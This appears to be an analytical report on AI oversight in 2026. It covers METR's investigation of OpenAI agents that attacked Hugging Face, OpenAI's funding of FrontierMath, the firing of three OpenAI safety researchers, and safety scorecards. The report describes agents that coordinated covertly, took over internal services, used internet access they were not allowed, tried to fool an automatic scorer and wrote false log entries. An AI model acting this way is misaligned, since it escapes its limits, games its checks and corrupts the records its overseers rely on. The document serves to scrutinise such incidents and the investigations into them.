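METR's published report states that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is worth more than a similar assurance from OpenAI would be, because the investigators saw the material before OpenAI removed it. Readers can reasonably infer that the investigators knew of no important deletion that the report doesn't mention. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts themselves were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign that they weren't.

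The statement covers only what mattered to the investigators' conclusions, which concern only the seven questions. A deleted fact about OpenAI's safeguards might matter a great deal to the public without affecting any of the seven answers. The statement also covers only what OpenAI removed from the report, not records that the investigators never received.

Some of the removals that METR discloses are substantial. OpenAI took out some context about how it trained and used the main model, and allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though the investigators' private report contained more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. In one place, METR warns that it may have rounded some figures in a way it deliberately does not explain. OpenAI generally cited intellectual property as its reason. It may well be right that competitors could learn from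 these details, but outsiders cannot judge this without seeing what OpenAI removed.

OpenAI also commented on successive drafts, on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A company can make a report much more favourable to itself without redacting anything, for example by asking for a finding to be moved from the first page to the fortieth. There is no evidence that OpenAI asked for anything like this, but readers could not tell from the summary statement if it had.

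### The investigators' worry about future invitations

METR's investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this affected "judgment calls" they made during drafting, editing and redaction. METR also relies on good working relationships with the companies. The investigators still stand by their substantive claims and their conclusions on the seven questions.

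The investigators were cautious partly for the public's benefit. If METR had humiliated OpenAI, the next company with a rogue agent might have kept quiet, leaving the public less informed. But the same reasoning could justify softening almost any criticism of a company that cooperates voluntarily. It protects the public least from the companies METR most needs to keep on good terms with.

Readers cannot tell from the footnote which judgment calls it refers to. They might have been trivial, such as choosing "unintended" over "reckless", or they might have affected which findings came first. Next time, METR could make this clear by publishing a list of the changes it made at the company's request, with confidential details removed. The company would have to agree, but a company that had asked only for factual corrections would have little to lose.

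Companies give METR free access that it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so it depends on them for more than a single investigation. An evaluator also needs candid contacts inside a company, and in October OpenAI dismissed METR's contact there, for reasons the two sides dispute.

### Was the investigation independent?

Critics thought the team was much too small and the scope much too narrow. They objected that agents had taken control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, yet no outsider had permission to investigate this in the same depth. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove text, refuse future access or stop providing free tokens. This critic wanted something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Several critics praised the investigators and directed their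 complaints at OpenAI.

The word "independent" fairly describes how the investigators reached their conclusions. OpenAI did not pay them, and they stand by the conclusions as their own. But the word is misleading if readers take it to mean that the investigators were free to choose what to investigate. They needed OpenAI's agreement for that, so however good their work was, OpenAI still had control over which parts of the incident the public could learn about from it.

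The investigators discuss at length a different kind of problem, their heavy use of AI to read the records. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so no human could have read them all in the time available. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

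The investigators caught some serious mistakes. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

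The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Critics said the method would fail completely if a company's models were covering for one another. They also asked why the investigators had not used another company's model. METR's report does not make clear whether OpenAI would have allowed this. Checking even a tenth of the transcripts with another company's model would have helped.

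This objection weakens some findings more than others. The estimate of about 1,200 agents on the message board rests partly on simple text searches. Claims about the agents' goals rest more heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation of their reasoning, and METR acknowledges that it could not carefully inspect some of those classifications. The investigators argue that they could not otherwise have done a comparable investigation in the time they had. They are probably right, but they had so little time because of what OpenAI had agreed to.

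In a summary for Redwood's website, Greenblatt (2026) repeated METR's view that the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents. There is a good case for this view, because OpenAI showed outsiders more than a thousand records of its agents' raw reasoning without being obliged to, and while its own investigation was still going on. It provided more data when the first set proved inadequate. Other defenders pointed out that even a limited outside investigation is much better than relying on the company alone.

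But the investigation's restrictions could also become a precedent. Another company could now offer an evaluator six days and seven questions, keep a right to redact, and point out that METR had praised those terms. The investigators reasonably praised the openness and listed the limits in the same report. Whether the precedent is a good one will depend on whether the next company treats these terms as a minimum or a maximum. Some reformers want compulsory audits, which would take that choice away from companies.

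### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, covers the longer period that the outsiders could not examine, from May to the company's response in late July. It says that in late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and getting internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. It also says that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

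On 5 July, after an internal service failed, staff found that agents had taken it over. They shut it down and made some repairs, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and it admits that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

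OpenAI published these dates in more detail than it had to, even though they reflect badly on it. An outside investigator would want to ask the staff involved who advised against stopping the test, what those people knew, whether anyone disagreed, and whether a deadline made it harder to stop. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, but METR and Redwood did not have permission to assess that response. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

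The two reports differ about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to steal solutions to their tasks. METR found that they had already worked out how to produce passing answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. In METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30. METR had not carefully checked these figures, and an agent could have both motives, so OpenAI's explanation seems more incomplete than wrong.

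A second difference is harder to explain. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given it. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, or only attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which METR never saw succeed either. Only OpenAI was able to compare the two reports and raise the discrepancy before publication, because it reviewed METR's drafts, while METR did not see OpenAI's report until it came out.

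Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents and had not answered Forlini's question about them. OpenAI quoted a short message that an agent had left in May, but not the more chilling examples its staff had shown at the security conference. METR summarised the instructions and printed several of the agents' messages.

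Zvi Mowshowitz was disappointed by OpenAI's report, which he thought mostly confirmed what people already knew and showed little self-reflection about decisions and safety culture. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he was far more impressed by the outside investigation. His complaint about culture is reasonable, but METR's report, which reveals more about the agents than about the people who were supposed to be watching them, could not fill that gap.

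### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had published its first Frontier Risk Report, a joint assessment of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in May 2026. The four companies gave METR access to the models and non-public information about how they used them. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including some in which the agents tried to hide what they had done. The report covered agents from all the major developers, so readers could see that the problem was not limited to one careless company.

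METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment yet of catastrophic risks from AI development. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. That conclusion must have been unwelcome to all four companies, so it is good evidence that an evaluator can depend on companies for access and still reach conclusions they dislike.

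The companies had some control over the published evidence. METR wrote a private report for each of them, and they could then approve which non-public evidence it released, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own announcement. A law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped METR structure the exercise and negotiate the agreements. A nonprofit without legal advice would have been at a disadvantage against companies with large legal departments.

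If companies must approve what a report publishes about them, the report can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose METR finds one worrying incident at each of four companies, and only three of the companies allow publication. The fourth looks safer than the others because it was less open. METR could guard against this by stating how many pieces of evidence each company refused to release, without describing them.

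METR ran a second round of risk assessments from August to October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The round began in the same month that METR was settling redactions with OpenAI. That does not mean METR went easy on anyone, but it shows why the worry about future invitations is practical. An evaluator that works with the same few companies every few months has to expect to deal with them again after any disagreement.

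### OpenAI's hidden funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, depended on OpenAI in a different way. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, but Epoch did not say so when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and it is most useful when developers have not seen the answers.

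On 20 December OpenAI presented its new model o3 and said it had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 2.0 per cent for the previous best. That day Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper, but still did not explain what OpenAI had received in return. The matter attracted wide attention in January 2025 after a contractor on the project wrote about it in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

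Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

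Epoch had also agreed to get permission before publicly naming OpenAI as a sponsor. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. In the weeks between, readers could not have known that a company whose models Epoch was testing had paid for the test. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" that raised questions about OpenAI's claims.

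Epoch admitted that, despite the contract, it had been free to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring them, and that many did not know. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports, citing the contractor's post, that more than 60 mathematicians still did not know after the o3 announcement. Had they known, some might have declined to help an AI company or asked for more money.

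None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems, and nobody has produced evidence that it did. But a developer can benefit from having a test without training on it. If it tries five versions of a model on the problems and releases the one that does best, the published score will tend to exaggerate how well that model does on new problems. The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems to check its models in a similar way.

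Epoch meant the 50 withheld solutions to help settle such doubts. A model that does much worse on those 50 problems than on the rest may have had an unfair advantage on the rest. According to *bruce's Shortform*, Epoch's public comments at first gave the impression that this safeguard was already in place, but the project's lead pointed out on 19 January that the withheld set did not yet exist.

A set of 50 problems is also rather small. A model that can really solve a quarter of such problems could easily get as few as 7 or as many as 18 right by chance, or about 14 to 36 per cent. The comparison would reveal a huge advantage but could easily miss a modest one.

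Epoch had apologised by 24 January. It promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly and proactively. By then OpenAI had commissioned even harder problems, so Epoch kept working with OpenAI but changed how it disclosed the relationship. This was reasonable, since good tests are expensive and AI companies need them and have the money to fund them.

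Epoch also has substantial funding from other sources. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. An earlier gift of $70,000 paid for improvements to FrontierMath. Funding on this scale makes it easier for Epoch to refuse a company's terms, but it also makes Epoch more dependent on a donor that has supported much of the field.

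Epoch could easily have avoided its mistake if its contract had let it name its sponsor from the start. METR's agreement with OpenAI similarly let METR describe the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. Disclosures like these reveal nothing about how to build a model or solve a problem. An evaluator that cannot get a clause permitting them has a good reason to turn down the work.

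## Staff who spoke out in 2026

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. About five weeks after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed him and two other members of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while they say they were doing their jobs. Almost all the public evidence comes from the two sides, in a letter, social media posts and company statements. Neither side has released the underlying records.

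### How the dispute unfolded

*The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. OpenAI first said that they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work depended on (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 2 October, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) mentioned reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

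On 7 October a research leader at OpenAI sent staff a memo, which OpenAI later gave to NPR without the leader's name. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes the leader as writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also "strongly" agreed with the recommendations the three had made to OpenAI's safety committees.

The three published those recommendations on 8 October, when they posted their letter and gave their own accounts on X. OpenAI replied on X the next morning that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in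 dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

OpenAI gave reporters a little more detail, but no examples. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and, in NPR's paraphrase, that the problem "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator. That wording suggests that at least some of the problem concerned that work.

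### What the three say they did

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, begins with their work at the company. Korbak, who had worked at Anthropic earlier in his career, joined OpenAI to study "chain-of-thought monitorability". Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or software can check it for signs of trouble, as long as it still reflects what the model is doing. Korbak had been trying to find out why monitoring this reasoning had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models.

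Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She helped run its work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up. Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research. At OpenAI he tested models for misalignment and worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

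The three first denied being the source of an article that the news site The Information had published on 1 September. It described a supposed new design that would make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. The three said they did not know who the source was, and that the article had damaged their own attempts to get AI companies to agree limits on such designs. That is a sensible argument that they had no motive to leak, but only the site's reporters and their source know whether the denial is true.

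Korbak's defence is that OpenAI had few settled rules for him to break. The company had never been through an outside investigation like this one and was still working out its policies during it. But in their carefully worded letter, the three wrote that they do not "believe" they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, which leaves open the possibility that Korbak told METR something OpenAI considered off limits.

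Balesni was more definite, writing on X that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. He had been negotiating with other AI companies over commitments to keep models monitorable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sending them.

Wang's case concerned access to an executive's inbox and apparently had nothing to do with evaluators. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

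The three also mentioned rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They said nobody at OpenAI had raised the rumours with them, so they had never had a chance to respond.

The letter is milder than what they posted alongside it. In the letter they complained about abrupt dismissals and shifting norms, but did not directly accuse OpenAI of punishing dissent. On X, Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. BNN Bloomberg's headline, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), therefore fits Balesni's account better than it fits the letter or Korbak's post, in which Korbak reported that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR.

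### What is agreed and what is disputed

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed all three in the same week, citing the handling of information. Wang accepts that she opened a message meant for somebody else. The two sides disagree about nearly everything that would show whether the dismissals were fair.

| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's public account | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
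| Were the rules clear? | OpenAI was still writing its policies on outside investigations | The policies were clear | Dated copies of the policies and any instructions to Korbak |
| Did Korbak tell METR too much? | He followed the norms of the time, and nobody told him which message was wrong | No details | His messages to METR, compared with what he had permission to share |
| Did Balesni share trade secrets? | Never | No details | The documents he sent and his managers' replies |
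| Did Wang misuse an inbox? | She opened one message by accident and reported it | No details | Her requests to IT, the access log and her message to the executive |
| Was safety work the real reason? | Balesni and Wang think so | No | How OpenAI treated other staff who broke the same rules |

OpenAI holds most of this evidence. METR presumably has its own copies of Korbak's messages, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

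How OpenAI treated other staff in similar cases matters most, because an employer can use a real breach as an excuse to dismiss someone. If a dozen employees had left old inbox access switched on and OpenAI dismissed only Wang, people would reasonably suspect another reason. Her work on pacing probably had nothing to do with it if OpenAI routinely dismisses anyone who opens an executive's email.

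Employers rarely discuss dismissals in public, often for decent legal and privacy reasons, but those reasons do not explain why OpenAI would refuse to tell the researchers themselves why they were dismissed. Korbak wrote that the company's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says he got no details and nothing in writing. OpenAI could send him the message it objected to, which would reveal nothing new to him because he wrote it, and tell him which rule the message broke.

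Altman was himself removed in 2023 without a full inquiry or a chance to respond, and the law firm that reviewed his removal faulted the old board for this. OpenAI says it investigated thoroughly this time, but if the researchers' account is right, they were not able to answer all the suspicions about them.

Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. In 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that the document in question contained nothing confidential, and that he had already annoyed OpenAI by sending its board a memo about the company's poor security. This is only his account, and companies with valuable secrets do dismiss people for leaking them, so two disputes of this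 kind are weak evidence of a habit of punishing critics.

### When talking to outsiders is part of the job

Korbak said, "Talking to METR was my job." OpenAI may have made its staff afraid to help evaluators even if it did not want to punish dissent.

An investigator might ask an OpenAI researcher whether two strange transcripts came from the same training run. The researcher could answer in one sentence, but the answer would reveal something about how the company trains its models. The researcher has instructions to cooperate with the investigation but also to protect sensitive information. A lawyer could say which instruction applies, but might take three days to reply, longer than the two-day visit OpenAI originally planned.

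Researchers will often answer an investigator's question if they expect only a mild reprimand for misjudging what they may say. If they have just seen a colleague lose his job, they will probably change the subject, and the investigator may never find out that they knew something. They bear all the risk of speaking, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Vague rules can therefore silence staff more effectively than strict ones, because cautious people who are unsure what they may say will also withhold things the rules allow.

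OpenAI's existing protections do not deal with this very well. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, the company promised to protect staff from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith. Employees may also go to government agencies or use an anonymous line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. These protections help someone with a complaint, but the researcher in the example is only answering a question, and cannot tell from a promise about raising concerns whether that is allowed.

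In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This was their most practical recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders should want it too, because clear rules would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff. The three also asked the company to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns internally and externally, to avoid any development that made its models harder to monitor, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access.

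They addressed these requests to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, and to the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and remained committed to bringing in evaluators.

### The rules OpenAI wrote in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first evaluators who would work inside the company. The three dismissed staff members had worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it has not done so.

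The promise of employee-like access has been kept less well. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can refuse their requests for more access, but Transluce may report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

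Korbak wrote that Altman's promise had been "just an awkward overpromise" and that OpenAI now wanted to retreat from it quietly, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In response to the wider criticism, OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the assessments over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had invited credible organisations when nobody had forced it to, but agreed that the terms fell short of what Altman had pledged.

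The terms most relevant to the October dispute cover Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff. Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo, it must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

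These rules should reassure approved staff, who will know they are allowed to talk. They are much less helpful to an engineer who has noticed a problem but isn't on the list, because the engineer would probably have to tell OpenAI about the approach. OpenAI has a fair reason to control these conversations, since evaluators also work with its competitors. It points out that assessors can ask to meet other employees, but they have to know whom to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

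### Two resignations from Anthropic

The best-known departures from Anthropic in 2026 were resignations. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left on 9 February and posted a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week. It described ethical concerns as the common factor but acknowledged that the exact reasons varied. Four departures from three companies are weak evidence of a trend, especially if the reasons differed.

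Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. Coxon left with a public letter, and NPR called the researcher's warnings about where AI was heading dire. The attack on Hugging Face had contributed to Coxon's decision to resign, although the agents involved were OpenAI's. Lawmakers also noticed, and CBS News, which called Coxon a whistleblower, reported that Coxon stood by the warning in later testimony.

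Coxon's warning is much harder to check than the claims in the OpenAI dispute. Someone could read Korbak's messages to METR alongside the rules and form a view of who was right, but a company's records are less help in judging a prediction about where AI is heading. The warning is still worth hearing because Coxon, as a former Anthropic researcher, is likely to know more than most people about what the company's models can do, though plenty of researchers with the same knowledge have stayed.

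Around the same time, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Altman's promise followed on 12 September. The evidence is too weak to credit Coxon with either pledge, since the Hugging Face attack had already put the whole industry under pressure.

In 2024 Anthropic gave up non-disparagement terms that would prevent criticism over safety, so it should not have been able to stop Coxon from making such criticism. A confidentiality agreement could still have kept Coxon from publishing test results or other internal evidence, so any lack of detail in Coxon's criticism would be as hard to interpret as it was in the "Right to Warn" letter.

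### Do those who leave speak for those who stay?

People who resign over safety are unrepresentative of a company's staff. They tend to be more worried or angrier than their colleagues, and journalists are more likely to quote them than people who leave for other reasons. Alarming resignation letters could keep appearing even at a company where 95% of staff were content.

People who leave can also misjudge why others left. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak to the reasons for every resignation among OpenAI's safety staff, but he suspected that others had left because they shared his belief that the company was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He may have been right, but someone who has just quit for that reason is likely to see it in others.

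This objection applies more to Sharma and Coxon than to the three researchers from OpenAI, whose departures were the company's decision. The three did choose to speak afterwards, though, and people who have just lost their jobs have obvious reasons to think badly of their employer.

Critics usually reply that employees who stay cannot speak. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and Korbak and colleagues also used the word "chilling" about the effect of their dismissals. This reply is plausible, but it is too convenient as the critics' only argument. Outsiders cannot tell whether a silent employee is contented or frightened, so silence is not evidence of hidden alarm.

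After the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for slower development of the most advanced systems. According to the three researchers' letter, 394 of them worked at OpenAI. The signatories still had jobs to lose, so worry about the pace of AI is not confined to people who leave.

Outsiders can learn much less from the petition about how OpenAI treats its critics. Asking the whole industry to slow down is safer than accusing one's employer, and OpenAI's leaders have since called for limits themselves. The signers were also self-selected, even though they stayed in their jobs.

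An embedded assessor could avoid much of this problem by choosing sixty OpenAI employees at random, promising never to tell the company who said what, and publishing how many declined to talk. The sample would include people who are neither on OpenAI's approved list nor angry enough to resign. OpenAI would have to change its November rules to allow this.

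## Scorecards and proposals for audits

Hardly any outsiders get to interview an AI company's staff, so most comparisons of the companies rely on what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), hosted by Stanford and written by researchers there and at Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, graded companies on how much they reveal about their main models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more broadly, from testing to military contracts. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scored only the text of companies' safety frameworks.

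| | Stanford index | AI Safety Index | Framework study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest edition | December 2025 | July 2026 | December 2025, with later revisions |
| Graders | University researchers | Seven outside experts | SaferAI researchers |
| Companies | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Evidence | A report on each company's main model | Public material and a survey | The text of the frameworks |
| How points add up | One point for each indicator met, up to 100 | Average of the experts' letter grades | Weighted average of 65 scores |
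| Results | IBM highest at 95; average 41 | Anthropic highest at C+; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed | Anthropic highest at 34%; median 18% |
| Change | Average down 17 points, on stricter criteria | Seven of the eight returning companies scored lower | Anthropic and Meta each a point below SaferAI's July 2025 scores |

### Grading openness and safety

The Stanford index measures only openness. A company that admitted skipping half its safety tests would deserve a higher score than one that skipped them and kept quiet. IBM's 95 was ten points above the best score of 2024, but IBM does not appear on either of the other scorecards.

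The fall in the average does not necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the researchers raised the standard for several indicators, added new ones and graded four companies for the first time. The average was still four points higher than in 2023. (Stanford University (2025) gives the latest average as 40, not 41.)

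Companies could also supply their own evidence. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, which came first on both of the other scorecards. They graded models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which are now well out of date.

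For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and sends it to experts. Each expert grades the areas they know about and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the grades to points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, then averages them within each area and averages the six results.

The overall letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell to a C from the C+ it received in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but its score only dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. DeepSeek's score fell much further, from 1.02 to 0.47. Only Meta improved overall. The institute had added two indicators on current harms, covering serious incidents and military use, but half of the returning companies improved on current harms, so the new indicators don't explain the general decline.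 Grades for risk assessment fell more, with Anthropic and OpenAI both going from B to C+ and all three Chinese companies dropping to F.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades for OpenAI don't reflect the July attack on Hugging Face or OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the experts are prominent critics of how companies develop AI. They include Stuart Russell, who had also endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter. Experts often have strong opinions, so this does not make their grades wrong. But one indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Readers who disagree with that campaign could reasonably ignore this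 indicator. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far the seven agreed.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models, because those customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is fair for some of the indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had no safety framework. Stelling and colleagues list Mistral among six companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one and had not done so.

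### How a company earns 75 per cent for its "speak-up culture"

Stelling and colleagues borrowed their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each of the 65 criteria on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, gave firm promises more credit than phrases like "may consider", and had two other researchers review the initial scores. They published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so anyone can check them. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

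One criterion is whether a company has "a strong speak-up culture". To score well, a company's framework must include clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to maintain a culture in which staff report violations. Microsoft's framework has one relevant sentence, which says that employees can report concerns about the framework, or about Microsoft's AI governance generally, through existing channels, with protection from retaliation and anonymity if they want it. The graders noted that Microsoft had an established whistleblower mechanism and gave the company 75 per cent on this criterion.

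xAI also got 75 per cent, for promising that staff could report violations anonymously without retaliation and could take imminent threats to public safety to the government. The graders called this "fairly light on details", although their own scale reserves 75 per cent for criteria that a company addresses in substantial detail. Anthropic got 90 per cent. Its framework also explained how a complaint about the executive in charge of the policy would reach the board, and ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

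OpenAI scored 25 per cent because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect staff from retaliation. OpenAI makes that promise in its separate Raising Concerns Policy, but the graders read only the frameworks. Meta, Google DeepMind and Amazon scored zero.

Two companies that each copied Microsoft's sentence into their frameworks would both get 75 per cent, even if they handled reports very differently. Suppose that at the first, staff made thirty reports last year, managers changed two launch plans as a result, and everyone who complained still works there. At the second, one engineer used the anonymous form, her manager guessed who had written it, she was off the project within a month, and nobody has used the form since.

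To judge whether a reporting channel works, an outsider would need to know how many people had used it, who read their reports and what happened to them afterwards. The number of reports would not be enough, since frightened staff may not report anything. An anonymous survey would help, as would interviews with people who had complained.

The criterion also has very little effect on a company's total score, so a company could treat dissenting staff terribly and lose almost no points. It makes up a third of the culture score, which is a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. Raising it from zero to 75 per cent would therefore add only about 0.6 percentage points to the total.

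### Documents and conduct

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scorecards like these mostly grade what companies write, and much less what they do. A careful company that publishes little may score worse than a careless one with a detailed policy, and a company may write impressive promises mainly for its reputation. The researchers give the example of xAI, which said in its framework that it would share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

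They reply that companies should make these promises in public so that outsiders can check whether they keep them. This is a good reply, since critics could not have faulted xAI for breaking a promise it had never made. Publication also lets outsiders notice when a company weakens its promises. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that would oversee safety decisions, while the next referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Google DeepMind also removed a numerical example, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, from its description of when a model would be speeding up AI research dangerously.

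Outsiders can check a promise only if it is specific and they can see whether the company has kept it. Microsoft's promise not to retaliate is specific enough, but an outsider would probably hear that Microsoft had broken it only if the victim went public. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current frameworks are better suited to helping companies develop their own practices than to holding them accountable. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, so all scored zero on that criterion.

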